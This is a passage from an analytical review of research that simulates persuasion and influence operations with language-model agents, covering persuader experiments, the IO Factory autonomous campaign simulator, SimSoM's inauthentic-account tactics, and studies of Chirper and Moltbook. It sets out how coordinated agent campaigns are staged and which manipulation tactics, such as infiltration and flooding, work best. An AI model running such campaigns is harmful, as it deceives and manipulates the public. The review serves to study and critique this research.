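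The direct results kept the same signs for all four models when the researchers added controls for lasting differences between agents, for the round, for the network and topic, and for the agent's previous score. The signs also stayed the same in each of the 11 topics separately. The relayed effect is less robust. It lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for network and topic, and regained it when they added the previous score.

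None of these controls amounts to random assignment, because an agent's place in the network still affects both its opinion and its feed. Neighbours start with similar scores, so the problem that Shalizi and Thomas described for friends applies to relays too. An agent whose opinion is already shifting may also follow new accounts, which changes what it sees next.

Exposure in the simulator is partly random. If an agent doesn't follow a persuader, each of that persuader's posts has a 30 percent chance of being eligible for the agent's feed. Comparing the eligible posts with the ineligible ones would come close to a randomised trial, provided that the log also recorded the ineligible posts. The study doesn't report such a comparison.

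### Movement that exposure doesn't explain

With one persuader, the exposure coefficients are close to zero, and their signs vary between models. Yet in the sparser networks, 69 to 83 percent of agents moved toward the persuader. In the regression, α includes any movement that doesn't depend on the number of exposures, and that movement could have several causes.

Perhaps the persuader did influence the agents, but the number of exposures hardly mattered. The lone persuader is the most-followed account and posts first in every round, so most agents probably saw its posts throughout. If one or two posts were enough, an agent with sixty exposures would have moved no further than one with forty. The number of exposures matters more when two persuaders compete, because each agent then sees some balance of posts from the two sides.

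The personas could also have pushed scores upward by themselves. With one persuader, the program turns scores into persona text on a lopsided scale, which has no label for disagreement. An agent below 0.3 has "no strong opinion yet", one from 0.3 to 0.5 leans toward agreeing, one from 0.5 to 0.7 somewhat agrees, and one at 0.7 or above strongly agrees. If the program uses this scale every time it updates a persona, an agent that simply plays its persona will climb:

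1. With no strong opinion, it answers "neutral" and scores 0.5.
2. The program now tells it that it somewhat agrees. It answers accordingly and scores 0.83.
3. The program tells it that it strongly agrees, and it scores 1.

All of this can happen without a persuader. With two persuaders, the scale has seven equal steps that match the seven answers, so an agent playing a neutral persona stays neutral. The labels could therefore explain part of the difference between the two settings. They can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o's averages levelled off around "somewhat agree" and the averages on cultural norms stayed below neutral.

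The starting point is also unclear, because the study uses "round-0" for both the score assigned from the network and a probe taken before the first post. If it measures change from the assigned score, an agent assigned a score of 0.1 and a neutral persona gains 0.4 the first time it answers in character.

Scores can also drift when agents only answer the same questions repeatedly. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric vehicles for twenty rounds and fill in a six-item questionnaire after each round. In a control, the agents had the same personas and could see their own earlier answers, but they did not write statements or read anyone else's.

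Disagreement was measured as the standard deviation of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, and it started at 0.47. For Claude Opus 5, it fell to 0.16 with discussion and 0.14 without, so the drop does not appear to come from discussion. For GPT-4.1, one of the four models in *Belief Cascades*, it fell to 0.34 with discussion but rose to 0.60 without. Compared with the control, discussion lowered GPT-4.1's disagreement by 0.26, twice the 0.13 that a before-and-after comparison would give.

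Agents did not always drift without discussion. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave agents firmly committed personas, no agent in any of the five models they tested changed sides without discussion, but 40 percent of Claude Opus 5 agents did after discussion. So other agents' statements can change an agent's answers, but how much of a change they explain depends on the model and the persona. These results come from three to five runs per condition.

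*Belief Cascades* has no control without a persuader, either among its 4,400 runs or in the extra tests in its appendices. The model's prior comes closest, but it was measured without a persona or network, and the check before round 1 shows only where agents start. We therefore can't tell how much of the movement toward a lone persuader would have happened anyway. The results with two persuaders are stronger evidence of influence, because agents moved in opposite directions depending on whose posts they had seen more of, which a general upward drift wouldn't produce.

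### Why the messages are a poor guide

Someone monitoring a real platform could read posts but would have no probe, so the researchers checked how much of the change appeared in the text. They had GPT-5 mini label the persuaders' messages with six principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocity, commitment, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. They looked for the same principles in the audience agents' text, along with hedging and statements of a changed view.

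Someone reading the posts would get a strong impression that the audience was mimicking the persuaders, but would see almost no sign of conversion. By the second or third round, 94.0 percent of audience messages shared a principle with an earlier message from a persuader. Only 0.18 percent announced that an opinion had reversed and 0.11 percent that one had hardened, while 12.4 percent softened an earlier position.

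Both figures need a baseline. About three quarters of persuader messages used commitment and half used social proof, so two persuaders who had never read each other's messages would often share a label. The figure for reversals would be low anyway, because many agents moved without changing sides, and an agent that did change sides would have reason to announce it only once. It still shows that counting announcements won't reveal how many agents moved.

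Many reactions contain no text at all. With one persuader, likes made up 76 to 80 percent of GPT-4.1 audience agents' actions.

The persuaders' plans aren't a reliable guide to their messages. Each persuader wrote down its strategy before acting, but only 72.7 percent of the planned persuasion principles appeared in the messages that followed. The largest gap was for social proof, the appeal to what other people think or do, which was in 84.8 percent of plans and 49.6 percent of messages. Labelling errors may account for part of the gap. Two people checked the labels on a sample of messages and judged 87.3 percent correct, but they didn't check the labels on the plans. Even with a campaign's internal notes, an investigator would do better to read what it posted.

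Siahkamari and colleagues found a similar mismatch between how agents responded in conversation and the opinions they reported when asked separately. Their agents accepted, rejected or ignored each argument, and the program moved a running score one point toward or away from the partner accordingly. This score equalled the agent's reported opinion only about a third of the time, and on average the two were about 1.4 points apart on the seven-point scale. Some of the difference comes from the scoring rule, since agreeing with one argument doesn't have to shift an opinion by a full point.

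### A network without persuaders

*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) studied how beliefs spread when no agent is running a campaign. Each of its 2,560 runs placed 48 agents in a network and gave them one medical statement, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma". The agents chose between "correct", "incorrect" and "neither", and the program read the probability of each answer. In each of ten rounds, an agent saw how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, and what their roles were, and then answered again.

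The researchers used 20 statements, half of them true, and 32 networks. All 15 models were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One was a generalist, and the other 14 had further training in a specialty, such as clinical medicine, chemistry or mathematics. An agent's role was only a label, so a medical model could appear to its neighbours as a mathematician. This allowed the researchers to separate the effect of an agent's underlying model from the effect of its label.

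Consensus is the share of agents that give the most common answer, whether or not it is right.

| Population | Consensus at start | Consensus at end |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists, all with the same role | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Generalists with random roles | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Mostly specialists, random roles | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Mostly specialists, matching roles | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Giving the generalists different roles made them change their answers more, but they often changed back, and consensus rose by only 0.03. When specialists replaced most of them, consensus rose by 0.18. Roles had an effect of 0.41 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant, and specialists added 1.41 standard deviations. Whether a specialist's role matched its training made no detectable difference.

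The comparison is uneven because 65 percent of the runs with generalists in random roles began in full agreement, so agreement could not increase. The specialists started further apart and never reached the generalists' level of agreement. Savcisens and colleagues also checked whether specialists moved more only because they were less sure of their first answers. Adjusting for initial certainty reduced the difference in how much agents moved by about 29 percent but hardly changed the effect on consensus.

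Their measure of influence has a built-in baseline:

influence = (how far an agent's neighbours follow it) − (how far randomly rewired neighbours follow it)

Following here means moving in the same direction one round later. The program calculates the second part by rewiring the links 20 times while keeping each agent's number of neighbours the same. Drift that affects all agents, such as the rise caused by a lopsided persona scale, mostly cancels out.

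The difference was about zero among identical generalists, 0.010 among generalists with random roles, and 0.023 among specialists with random roles. Some specialists were consistently more influential than others, but an agent's identity accounted for at most 5.75 percent of the variation in influence. Savcisens and colleagues describe this as a tendency toward opinion leaders, not a fixed hierarchy. They also treat the measure as an association, because sharing other neighbours can make two neighbours move together.

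The overall split of opinion was the best predictor of where a group would end up. A simple statistical model given only each agent's current answer and this split reproduced the course of consensus with 92 to 98 percent fidelity. Replacing the overall split with the answers of an agent's actual neighbours gave slightly worse results. In mixed populations, however, the researchers could better predict a particular agent's answer when they included its language model and role.

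These results are relevant to *Belief Cascades* because every run in that paper uses copies of one model. When two persuaders cancel each other out, the same prior influences every agent, while a population with several models would have several priors. But agents in the coevolution study judged medical facts from a tally of opinions and never read an argument, so the study can't show how a mixed population would respond to persuaders. Neither study compared its agents with people.

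## Matched comparisons: the same population with and without a campaign

*Belief Cascades* had no runs without a persuader, so it can't show how far opinions would have moved anyway. Olejnik and colleagues built that comparison into IO Factory, a simulator that runs the same audience once with a campaign and once without.

IO Factory uses OASIS for its accounts, feeds and follow links. Its campaign agents have public accounts like the rest of the population, but they also receive private guidance from a manager. The manager is an agent that has no account and reads summaries of the campaign's progress. A campaign has ten phases, in which the agents study the audience, develop a message, publish and spread it, then assess the response and adjust.

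Before each run, people choose what the campaign should change, in which direction and within what limits. In *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, Olejnik calls the operation autonomous because the manager and campaign agents then choose each action themselves.

### From a post to a changed score

Each audience agent has a score from 0 to 10 on the campaign's topic. If the topic is trust in public institutions, a high score stands for seeing them as competent and fair, and a low score for seeing them as corrupt or incompetent. A campaign post can change the score only by this route:

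1. A campaign agent proposes a post. If the rules of the current phase allow it, the program adds the post to the platform's database.
2. A feed, search or recommendation rule makes the post visible to an audience agent.
3. The audience agent encounters the post. If the encounter meets the study's criteria, the program records an exposure.
4. A language model acting as a judge rates the post's relevance to the topic, the side it takes and its persuasiveness, along with its own confidence in that reading.
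5. A fixed formula converts these ratings into a change in the agent's score, which may be zero.

Posts by other audience agents can change scores in the same way, so scores also move in runs without a campaign. The formula is

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

- Δ is the change in the score.
- p is the persuasiveness that the judge gives the post.
- τ is the agent's trust in the account that the post came from.
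- u is a weight for how readily this particular agent's score changes.
- r is a repetition weight, which falls when the agent sees the same post again.
- λ is the rate of change that the researchers set for the topic.
- d is the direction of the post, positive if it points up the scale and negative if it points down.
- γ is the judge's confidence.

The program adds Δ to the old score and cuts off anything below 0 or above 10. The repetition weight is

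r = max(ρ_min, ρⁿ)

where n is the number of times the agent has already had a processed exposure to that post, ρ is the factor by which each repetition reduces the effect, and ρ_min is the lowest weight allowed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audience agent has a score of 5.20 for trust in institutions and sees a post accusing a ministry of corruption. Let p = 0.6, τ = 0.5, u = 1, λ = 0.2, d = −1 and γ = 0.8. On the first exposure n = 0, so r = 1 and

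Δ = 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 × (−1) × 0.8 = −0.048

The score falls to 5.152. If ρ = 0.5, a second exposure to the same post lowers it by another 0.024 and a third by 0.012.

The repetition weight applies to each post, not to the argument it makes. With ρ_min = 0.1, seeing this post ten times would lower the score by about 0.12. Ten differently worded posts with the same ratings would lower it by 0.48, because each counts as new. The formula therefore favors campaigns that vary their wording, which supposedly helps make swarms more effective than older botnets. IO Factory can't test whether varied wording really has this advantage, because the researchers built it into the formula.

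### Directional lift

To measure the campaign's effect, Olejnik and colleagues compare the average change in the audience's scores with and without the campaign:

L = q × [(A_T − A₀) − (B_T − B₀)]

Here L is the directional lift for one topic in one pair of runs. A₀ and A_T are the audience's average scores at the start and end of the run with the campaign, and B₀ and B_T are the same averages for the run without it. The sign q is 1 if the campaign is meant to raise the score and −1 if it is meant to lower it, so a positive lift always means movement in the campaign's direction.

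Suppose that average trust falls from 5.20 to 4.70 with a campaign against public institutions, and from 5.20 to 5.05 without it. Then

L = −1 × [(−0.50) − (−0.15)] = 0.35

Olejnik and colleagues tested two campaigns. One was meant to increase both support for eating insects and trust in Russia, and the other was meant to reduce trust in public institutions. For each campaign, they compared 13 matched pairs of runs. Every run had 10,000 audience agents, and one run in each pair also had 1,000 campaign agents. All the agents used Gemma 4 31B.

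| Outcome | Directional lift | Exposures that changed a score | Audience posts on the topic | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for eating insects (up) | 0.132 | 29.3% | 1.0% | 0.494 |
| Trust in Russia (up) | 0.130 | 33.5% | 2.9% | 0.494 |
| Trust in public institutions (down) | 0.336 | 90.4% | 42.6% | 0.494 |

All three lifts are statistically significant (p < 0.001 after correction for testing three outcomes) but small, at 1.3 to 3.4 percent of the scale. The researchers treated each pair of runs as one observation. With only 13 pairs, a p-value this low means that scores moved in the campaign's direction in nearly every pair.

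Reach is the share of audience agents with a recorded interaction involving a campaign account. It was 0.494 for both campaigns and hardly varied between runs, so the network and feed rules probably determined it more than the message did. Yet the lift for public institutions was about two and a half times the other two. A study that measured only reach would have rated the campaigns as equally effective.

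The difference in lift may have more to do with the topics than with the campaigns. Many ordinary political posts touch on public institutions, while few mention eating insects, so the judge had more relevant material to rate in the institutions campaign. Audience agents had about 60 processed exposures each in that campaign and 50 in the others. Multiplying these by the shares in the table gives about 54 score changes per agent for institutions, 17 for Russia and 15 for insects. The lift wasn't proportional to these counts, presumably because changes in opposite directions cancel out and the calculation subtracts the change in the baseline.

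The campaigns also differed in the number of topics and the direction of change, so we can't conclude that trust is easier to destroy than to build. Olejnik and colleagues interpret the two campaigns separately for these reasons.

Support for eating insects and trust in Russia rose by almost the same amount, but the audience wrote roughly three times as many posts about Russia as about eating insects. This ratio is imprecise because the share of posts about insects varied considerably between runs. Someone who judged the campaign by how much the audience discussed each topic would have thought it much more successful on Russia. There is no record of how often the audience discussed each topic in the runs without a campaign, so we don't know how much of the discussion the campaign caused.

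An average can hide large differences within the audience. In the institutions runs, scores were more widely spread with the campaign (4.71) than without it (3.87). The campaign may therefore have greatly lowered some agents' trust and barely affected others'.

### How much of the change the researchers assumed

In IO Factory, a formula updates each audience agent's opinion score, and the language model is never prompted for the agent's opinion. In *Belief Cascades*, the model answers a stance probe after seeing the feed. IO Factory's score moves in a post's direction if the post is relevant, the judge rates it as persuasive, and the agent has some trust in its source. The formula has no separate term for an agent that finds an argument unconvincing or reacts against it. The agent's existing opinion doesn't affect the change either, except at the ends of the scale or if the researchers build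 it into another term, such as u.

Some positive lift was therefore almost inevitable once the campaign agents had written one-sided posts and the audience had seen them. The size of the lift depends on settings such as λ. Doubling λ would roughly double every score change, and probably the lift as well, even if the agents wrote and read the same things. The experiment does show that language-model agents can carry a campaign through all its phases and reach an audience with relevant material.

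The same model writes the campaign's posts and judges their persuasiveness, and it may rate its own style of argument as more persuasive than people would. The manager's summaries also include the changes in the audience's scores, which a real campaign would not have.

Olejnik and colleagues say that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. The audience, the platform rules and the scale are all artificial, the judge's ratings aren't ground truth, and other models might produce different campaigns. They recommend checking the ratings against human judgments and repeating the runs with different models and judge prompts. They also ran the simulator with 100,000 audience agents and 10,000 campaign agents, but they present this as a test of scale and base their evidence of movement on the smaller matched runs.

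### Presence is not coordination

The baseline removes all 1,000 campaign agents, along with their posts and their manager. Directional lift therefore measures the total effect of adding those agents, including the effect of more accounts to follow, more posts to read and more one-sided material on the topic. It doesn't isolate the effect of coordination, because 1,000 uncoordinated agents with the same view might have produced the same lift by posting the same amount.

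Comparing runs can't settle this either. IO Factory scored every campaign in both designs 1.000 for coordinated posting, so there are no campaigns with less coordination to compare. The simulator's phase rules also mention a "silent-control run", which skips writing the messages, but the paper reports no results from one. If the campaign accounts stay on the platform in such a run, it could separate the effect of having extra accounts from the effect of what they post.

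*A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (2024), an earlier election simulation, kept the number of accounts fixed. It ran 20 agents as a control, then turned one of the voters into a malicious supporter of a candidate called Bill. The lead of Bill's opponent seemed to disappear within about five episodes. But the malicious agent also used social media more than the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its goal and tactics from that of its higher activity. The simulation had only one such agent, so it didn't test coordination.

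To measure coordination, researchers would need to run the same population under three conditions:

- No campaign agents.
- 1,000 campaign agents with the same goal but no manager, no shared message and no knowledge of one another.
- 1,000 campaign agents that coordinate and publish the same number of posts as the uncoordinated ones.

In a hypothetical example where the lift is 0.25 without coordination and 0.33 with it, coordination would account for 0.08 and the number of agents posting for the cause would account for the other 0.25.

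Even when the number of posts is held equal, coordinated agents can reach more people, for instance by re-sharing one another's posts. The comparison should count this advantage. But to find out whether coordinated messages are also more persuasive each time someone sees one, researchers would also have to equalise the number of times people see the messages.

Usman and Williamson come closest to this second comparison. They found that four sources had no reliable advantage over one at equal exposure. On a scale from −3 to +3, four accounts moved opinion 0.057 further toward the campaign's side than one account did in the main group of models, and 0.040 less far in the larger models. But the four accounts wrote their posts independently from the same prompt, so the experiment tests the number of sources, not their teamwork. Orlando and colleagues varied the teamwork among a fixed number of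 campaign agents, but measured uptake instead of belief.

Researchers can also hold the number of accounts equal when they study real campaigns. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) used Twitter data from state-backed operations to build networks of who retweeted whom. They simulated the spread of a message from the real campaign accounts, then from the same number of accounts chosen at random or from the network's well-connected core. In the simulation, each account that receives the message has one chance to pass it to each of its neighbours.

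Some operations reached as many accounts as the core did, or more, while others reached far fewer. In a separate analysis of 49,331 retweet cascades from the 2019 British election, coordinated accounts had little influence compared with what the same number of accounts could have had in the best positions. Both analyses compare positions in a network, which a group might owe to coordination or simply to having popular members. Neither measures what readers came to believe.

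### Inauthentic accounts that follow simple rules

Before IO Factory, researchers had compared simulated networks with and without manipulation, using agents that don't run on language models. In a 2026 Salon article, the computer scientist Filippo Menczer describes a simulation of inauthentic accounts in which infiltration was by far the most effective tactic. The article doesn't name the model, but his *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views* describes the same result and calls the model SimSoM. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) report the full study in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*.

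Messages in SimSoM have no text. Each has a quality and an appeal, both numbers between 0 and 1. At each step, an agent is equally likely to post a new message or reshare one of the 15 in its feed. If it reshares, the probability that it picks message m is

P(m) = aₘeₘrₘ / Σ aⱼeⱼrⱼ

where a is the message's appeal, e is the number of times that accounts the agent follows have shared it, and r is its recency, which declines over time. The sum covers all the messages in the feed.

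Suppose a feed holds two equally recent messages, each shared twice, with appeals of 0.25 and 1. The agent reshares the second with probability 2 / (0.5 + 2) = 0.8. The formula doesn't include quality, so whether the more appealing message is true doesn't affect this probability.

The ordinary agents follow one another according to the real follow links of 10,006 Twitter accounts from 2017. Truong and colleagues added about 500 inauthentic accounts, which post only messages with a quality of 0, and varied three tactics:

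- Infiltration is the probability that an ordinary agent follows any given inauthentic account. It ranged from 0.01 to 10 percent.
- Flooding is the number of times an inauthentic account shares each message, which makes the message look more popular. It ranged from 1 to 64.
- Deception is the probability that an inauthentic account's message has the maximum appeal. It ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

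The outcome measure is relative quality, the average quality of messages in ordinary agents' feeds divided by the same average in runs without inauthentic accounts. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Tactics | Infiltration | Relative quality |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration only | 10% | Below 50% |
| Maximum flooding | 1% | Below 70% |
| Maximum deception | 1% | About 70% |
| Maximum flooding or maximum deception | 10% | 40% |
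| Maximum flooding and maximum deception | 10% | 30% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration does the most damage, but the ranking depends on the parameter ranges they chose. At 10 percent infiltration, an ordinary agent follows about 50 inauthentic accounts and about 180 ordinary ones, so more than a fifth of the accounts it follows are inauthentic. At 1 percent, it follows about five inauthentic accounts. Gaining that many followers may be much harder than posting more often, and the model doesn't account for how hard either is.

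Targeting particular users made the campaign less harmful overall. Average quality was higher when inauthentic accounts gained their followers mainly among popular users, or among users on one side of politics, than when they gained followers at random. The poor messages ended up in the same feeds, where they competed with one another, and the rest of the network saw fewer of them. But the targeted users were worse off, so targeting might still be more effective for a campaign meant to influence only those users.

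SimSoM also shows that counting only shares can greatly understate how many agents see a message. About ten times as many agents saw a message as reshared it. For the same increase in reshares, exposure grew faster for messages from inauthentic accounts than for those from ordinary accounts.

As in IO Factory, the baseline removes the inauthentic accounts, so relative quality measures the effect of their presence. Comparisons between tactics keep the number of these accounts the same, but flooding changes how much they share. No condition tests whether they do better by working together.

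The agents in SimSoM have no opinions that could change and no perception of what others think. SimSoM therefore cannot test Menczer's argument in Salon that AI swarms could use infiltration to make their views look widely shared and so create a synthetic consensus, though the argument may well be true. Truong and colleagues write that they studied only whether manipulation can suppress quality, not whether it can lead a population to a particular opinion.

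SimSoM also leaves out search and personalised recommendations. It gives all ordinary agents the same level of activity, a simplification that *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) removed in an extension of the model. SimSoM's results do agree with one finding from Twitter data, that false claims tended to spread further than true ones.

*If It Looks Like a User* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely checked simulators of this kind against the outcomes of real interventions. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) made such a check by using language-model agents to simulate a real Facebook experiment that encouraged people to vote. Influence spread through the simulated network as it had through the real one, but the simulated effects tended to be larger. The agents began seeing campaign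 messages 30 days before the election, interacted mainly through the network, and had none of the offline contacts that also affect whether people vote.

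## Observation of agent-only platforms: Chirper and Moltbook

Chirper and Moltbook are public social networks whose members are language-model agents. These agents have no common campaign, and researchers can only observe the agents' behavior. In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the agents' instructions and could rerun a population without its campaign.

Chirper resembles X. Agents, called Chirpers, usually start with a persona, or "backstory". The program then repeatedly prompts them to choose an action, such as posting, replying, searching, following or unfollowing.

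Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and resembles Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topical communities, and officially, people can only watch. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program on the owner's computer that wakes the agent at regular intervals. On each visit, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through tasks such as reading the feed and perhaps commenting.

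### Linked agents on Chirper grew more alike

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts that 32,000 Chirper agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. It averaged the embeddings of each agent's posts and measured the cosine similarity between these averages.

They report that agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents. The calculation in their appendix gives something slightly different:

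ratio = (average similarity to accounts the agent follows) / (average similarity to accounts it doesn't follow)

An agent with averages of 0.38 and 0.20 would have a ratio of 1.9. So the followed accounts were nearly twice as similar, but the ratio doesn't measure the probability of following. The definition also doesn't limit the posts in an agent's average by date. If posts made after the follow are included, some of this similarity may have developed later.

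Linked agents also became more similar the longer they had been linked, becoming about six times as similar within a year. This happened both to agents with a backstory and to the 4,805 without one. Hashemi and Macy consider the increase consistent with social influence, although they call their study descriptive rather than causal.

Dropped links could produce some of the same growth. Suppose half the links join agents with a similarity of 0.1 and half join agents with a similarity of 0.5, for an average of 0.3. If agents unfollow all the dissimilar accounts, the average rises to 0.5, though no agent has changed how it writes. Hashemi and Macy don't explain how they handle dropped links in their average. Tracking the same pairs throughout, even after they unfollow each other, would remove this problem. Agents would have to drop a very large number of links to raise the average sixfold this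 way, so dropped links probably aren't the whole explanation.

Linked agents would also grow more alike if all agents on the platform did. There is some evidence of this on Chirper, where posts became easier for a commercial detector to recognise as AI-written over time. Hashemi and Macy suggest that the agents reinforced one another's style, but a change in the underlying model could have the same effect.

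Subtracting the change among unlinked pairs would remove this platform-wide drift, much as directional lift subtracts the change in a run without a campaign. Hashemi and Macy got the ratio of 1.91 by comparing followed with unfollowed accounts. Repeating that comparison separately for links of each age would test influence more fairly.

Their other evidence has similar gaps. Agents' posts moved away from their backstories over time, but each agent's memory was also filling up with its own earlier posts, which could cause this change without any influence from other agents. Adding information about an agent's neighbours improved predictions of its political leaning (the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 64.2 to 69.2), but as with Ian and Joey, neighbours can help predict an agent's leaning without influencing it.

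Hashtags look more promising, because a new one has a baseline close to zero. The tag #AIRights reached 1,833 agents, and #KillAllHumans reached 91. The first account to use #AIRights had 71 followers, while the first to use #KillAllHumans had 9. Hashemi and Macy suggest that the first account's central position helped #AIRights spread. With only two hashtags, it's hard to separate the effect of position from the appeal of the slogan. Unlike the secret hashtag in the ten-and-forty experiment, #AIRights is also a tag that some agents could have invented for themselves.

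### A before-and-after test on Moltbook

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used a more direct test. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they compared what the agent had posted before with what it posted afterwards:

Δ = S(after, target) − S(before, target)

The target is the post the agent commented on. S is the average cosine similarity between the target and the agent's posts in a window of, for example, 20 posts. A positive Δ means the agent's later posts are closer to the target.

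Suppose an agent comments on a post about encryption. Its previous 20 posts have an average similarity of 0.22 to that post, and its next 20 have 0.25, so Δ = 0.03. The increase could be due to influence, or encryption could have been in the news that week. Li, Li and Zhou therefore repeated the calculation with posts chosen at random from the same day, none of which the agent had commented on. If Δ is also 0.03 for those posts, the increase isn't evidence that the post it commented on influenced the agent.

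The values of Δ centred on zero and largely overlapped with the random baseline. Comparing wording instead of embeddings gave the same result.

They also tested whether agents learn from votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive windows of, for example, ten, and took the top and bottom 30 percent of each window by upvotes minus downvotes. They then measured whether the next window had moved toward the successful posts and away from the unsuccessful ones:

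NP = [d(next, bottom) − d(current, bottom)] − [d(next, top) − d(current, top)]

Here d is one minus the cosine similarity between the average embeddings of two groups of posts. If an agent's distance from its successful posts falls from 0.30 to 0.26 and its distance from its unsuccessful posts rises from 0.30 to 0.34, then NP = 0.04 − (−0.04) = 0.08.

For the baseline, the researchers shuffled the scores among the posts in each window and recalculated NP. This preserves the agent's writing and its drift but removes any connection with the votes. The real values again centred on zero and nearly matched the shuffled ones.

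Li, Li and Zhou call this "interaction without influence". Other measurements support this description. Among agents with at least ten posts, those that changed did so in unrelated directions, with no general movement toward the platform's average. The most central accounts in the comment network also kept changing, so no lasting group of leaders formed.

The tests could still miss some kinds of influence. If commenting raised the similarity of the agent's next post by 0.20 but didn't affect later posts, the average over 20 posts would rise by only 0.01. The researchers judged both results by how far the distributions overlapped, which makes a small average shift hard to see. Agents may also have read some of the random posts without commenting on them, so the baseline may include exposure too. And an agent could change its mind about encryption without its embeddings changing much.

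The voting test might show little effect even for an agent that did learn from votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9 percent of Moltbook posts received no upvotes, and when most of the ten posts in a window have the same score, dividing them into successful and unsuccessful ones is partly arbitrary.

### Sorting or adaptation

*Attraction, Not Adaptation*, by Li, Han and colleagues, covers 3.1 million posts by about 179,000 agents over 100 days. It found that 12 of 42 communities converged, but their long-standing members did not. Communities also grew apart from one another in word use, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two communities use each word at the same rate as each other and rises as their vocabularies separate. The average over all pairs of communities rose from 0.39 to 0.52.

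They attribute this to attraction and retention. The evidence for attraction is that newcomers fit the community they joined more closely (0.47 against 0.34). This held in 41 of the 42 communities, across 21,849 arrivals.

To study retention, the researchers split the agents in each community by how close their posts were to the community's average. The closer half stayed active for 3.69 weeks on average, only about two days longer than the other half's 3.40 weeks. The closer half also posted more, at 8.1 posts a week compared with 6.8. Multiplying the averages gives very roughly 30 posts for a conforming agent and 23 for a nonconforming one, which would shift a community's mix of posts somewhat.

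The evidence for attraction is ambiguous because an agent may have seen the community's posts before writing its first one. Li, Han and colleagues note that an agent writes from its instructions and whatever else is in its prompt at the time. An agent that read a few recent posts and copied their style would appear compatible on arrival, even though the community had influenced it within that single prompt. Posts in a cybersecurity forum also tend to be about cybersecurity, whoever writes them.

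Li, Han and colleagues checked whether agents' public profiles could explain the fit. Profiles accounted for only 5.6 percent of the variation, and newcomers with generic descriptions, such as "An autonomous agent powered by AI", still fitted their own community better by 0.10. Zerhoudi and colleagues similarly found that 97.9 percent of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. So the agents probably weren't sorting themselves by their stated interests. They could have been following private instructions or imitating what they read.

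Agents that post in several communities could help to distinguish adjustment from sorting. If the same agent writes differently in each community, it is adjusting to its surroundings, but sorting is the better explanation if it writes the same way everywhere.

Communities with a higher turnover of agents converged less, and turnover accounted for 36 percent of the variation between communities. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that newcomers drive convergence, because sorting works through arrivals and departures, so one might expect more turnover to produce more convergence. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that a stable core helps a community develop its own language, but the stable agents themselves weren't converging.

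The result for long-standing members seems more reliable. It is evidence against slow adaptation over months, but agents could have adapted in their first few days and then stopped changing.

### Agents do respond to what is in front of them

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reach a different conclusion about votes. They followed 148,000 agents during Moltbook's first month and compared each agent's posts before and after its most upvoted post. Of the 9,214 agents with usable profiles, 71 percent wrote posts that were less similar to their profiles afterwards, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues interpret this as drift caused by social rewards.

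The before-and-after comparison has no control equivalent to the shuffled votes. In a separate analysis, the average similarity between agents' profiles and everything they had written so far fell from 0.509 after one day to 0.476 after seven. The same comparison around a randomly chosen post might therefore also show a decline.

A shared trend also changed what many agents posted. On February 9, agents published 356,389 posts in a fixed format for creating a cryptocurrency token, 96 percent of that day's posts. These posts resemble almost no agent's profile. Unless the analysis excluded them, an agent that received its best score on February 5 and began publishing them four days later would appear to have changed because of the upvotes.

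Feng and colleagues also report that the most popular agents published about 60 percent of their posts after their best-scoring one, compared with about 35 percent for less popular agents. But agents that keep posting have more chances to collect votes, so activity may cause popularity as well as result from it.

Even if upvotes did change the agents, this wouldn't contradict Li, Li and Zhou, who tested whether agents moved toward the posts that earned votes. Feng and colleagues tested whether agents moved away from their profiles, which an agent could do without moving toward those posts.

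There is better evidence that agents respond to hostility with hostility. In threads that began with a hostile post, 13.7 percent of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6 percent in other threads. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9 percent of later replies were also hostile, compared with 11.1 percent when it was not. Some subjects attract hostility from everyone, so contagion does not explain all of the difference. Most hostile comments received no reply.

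Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, examined negative sentiment more broadly, using 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments. They compared replies to negative content with a baseline in which they shuffled the labels to remove any link between replies and the posts above them.

| | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
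|---|---|---|---|
| After negative content | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| After negative content, with shuffled labels | 19.6% | 53.7% | 26.7% |

Ben chaabane and colleagues conclude that agents mostly neutralise negativity, because over half of the replies are neutral. But neutral replies are just as common after shuffling, so there is no sign that negative content causes them. Negative content is, however, followed by about ten percentage points more negative replies and ten points fewer positive ones, a modest contagion effect. Removing the most active tenth of agents lowered the share of negative replies to 23.5 percent, so highly active accounts contributed to this effect.

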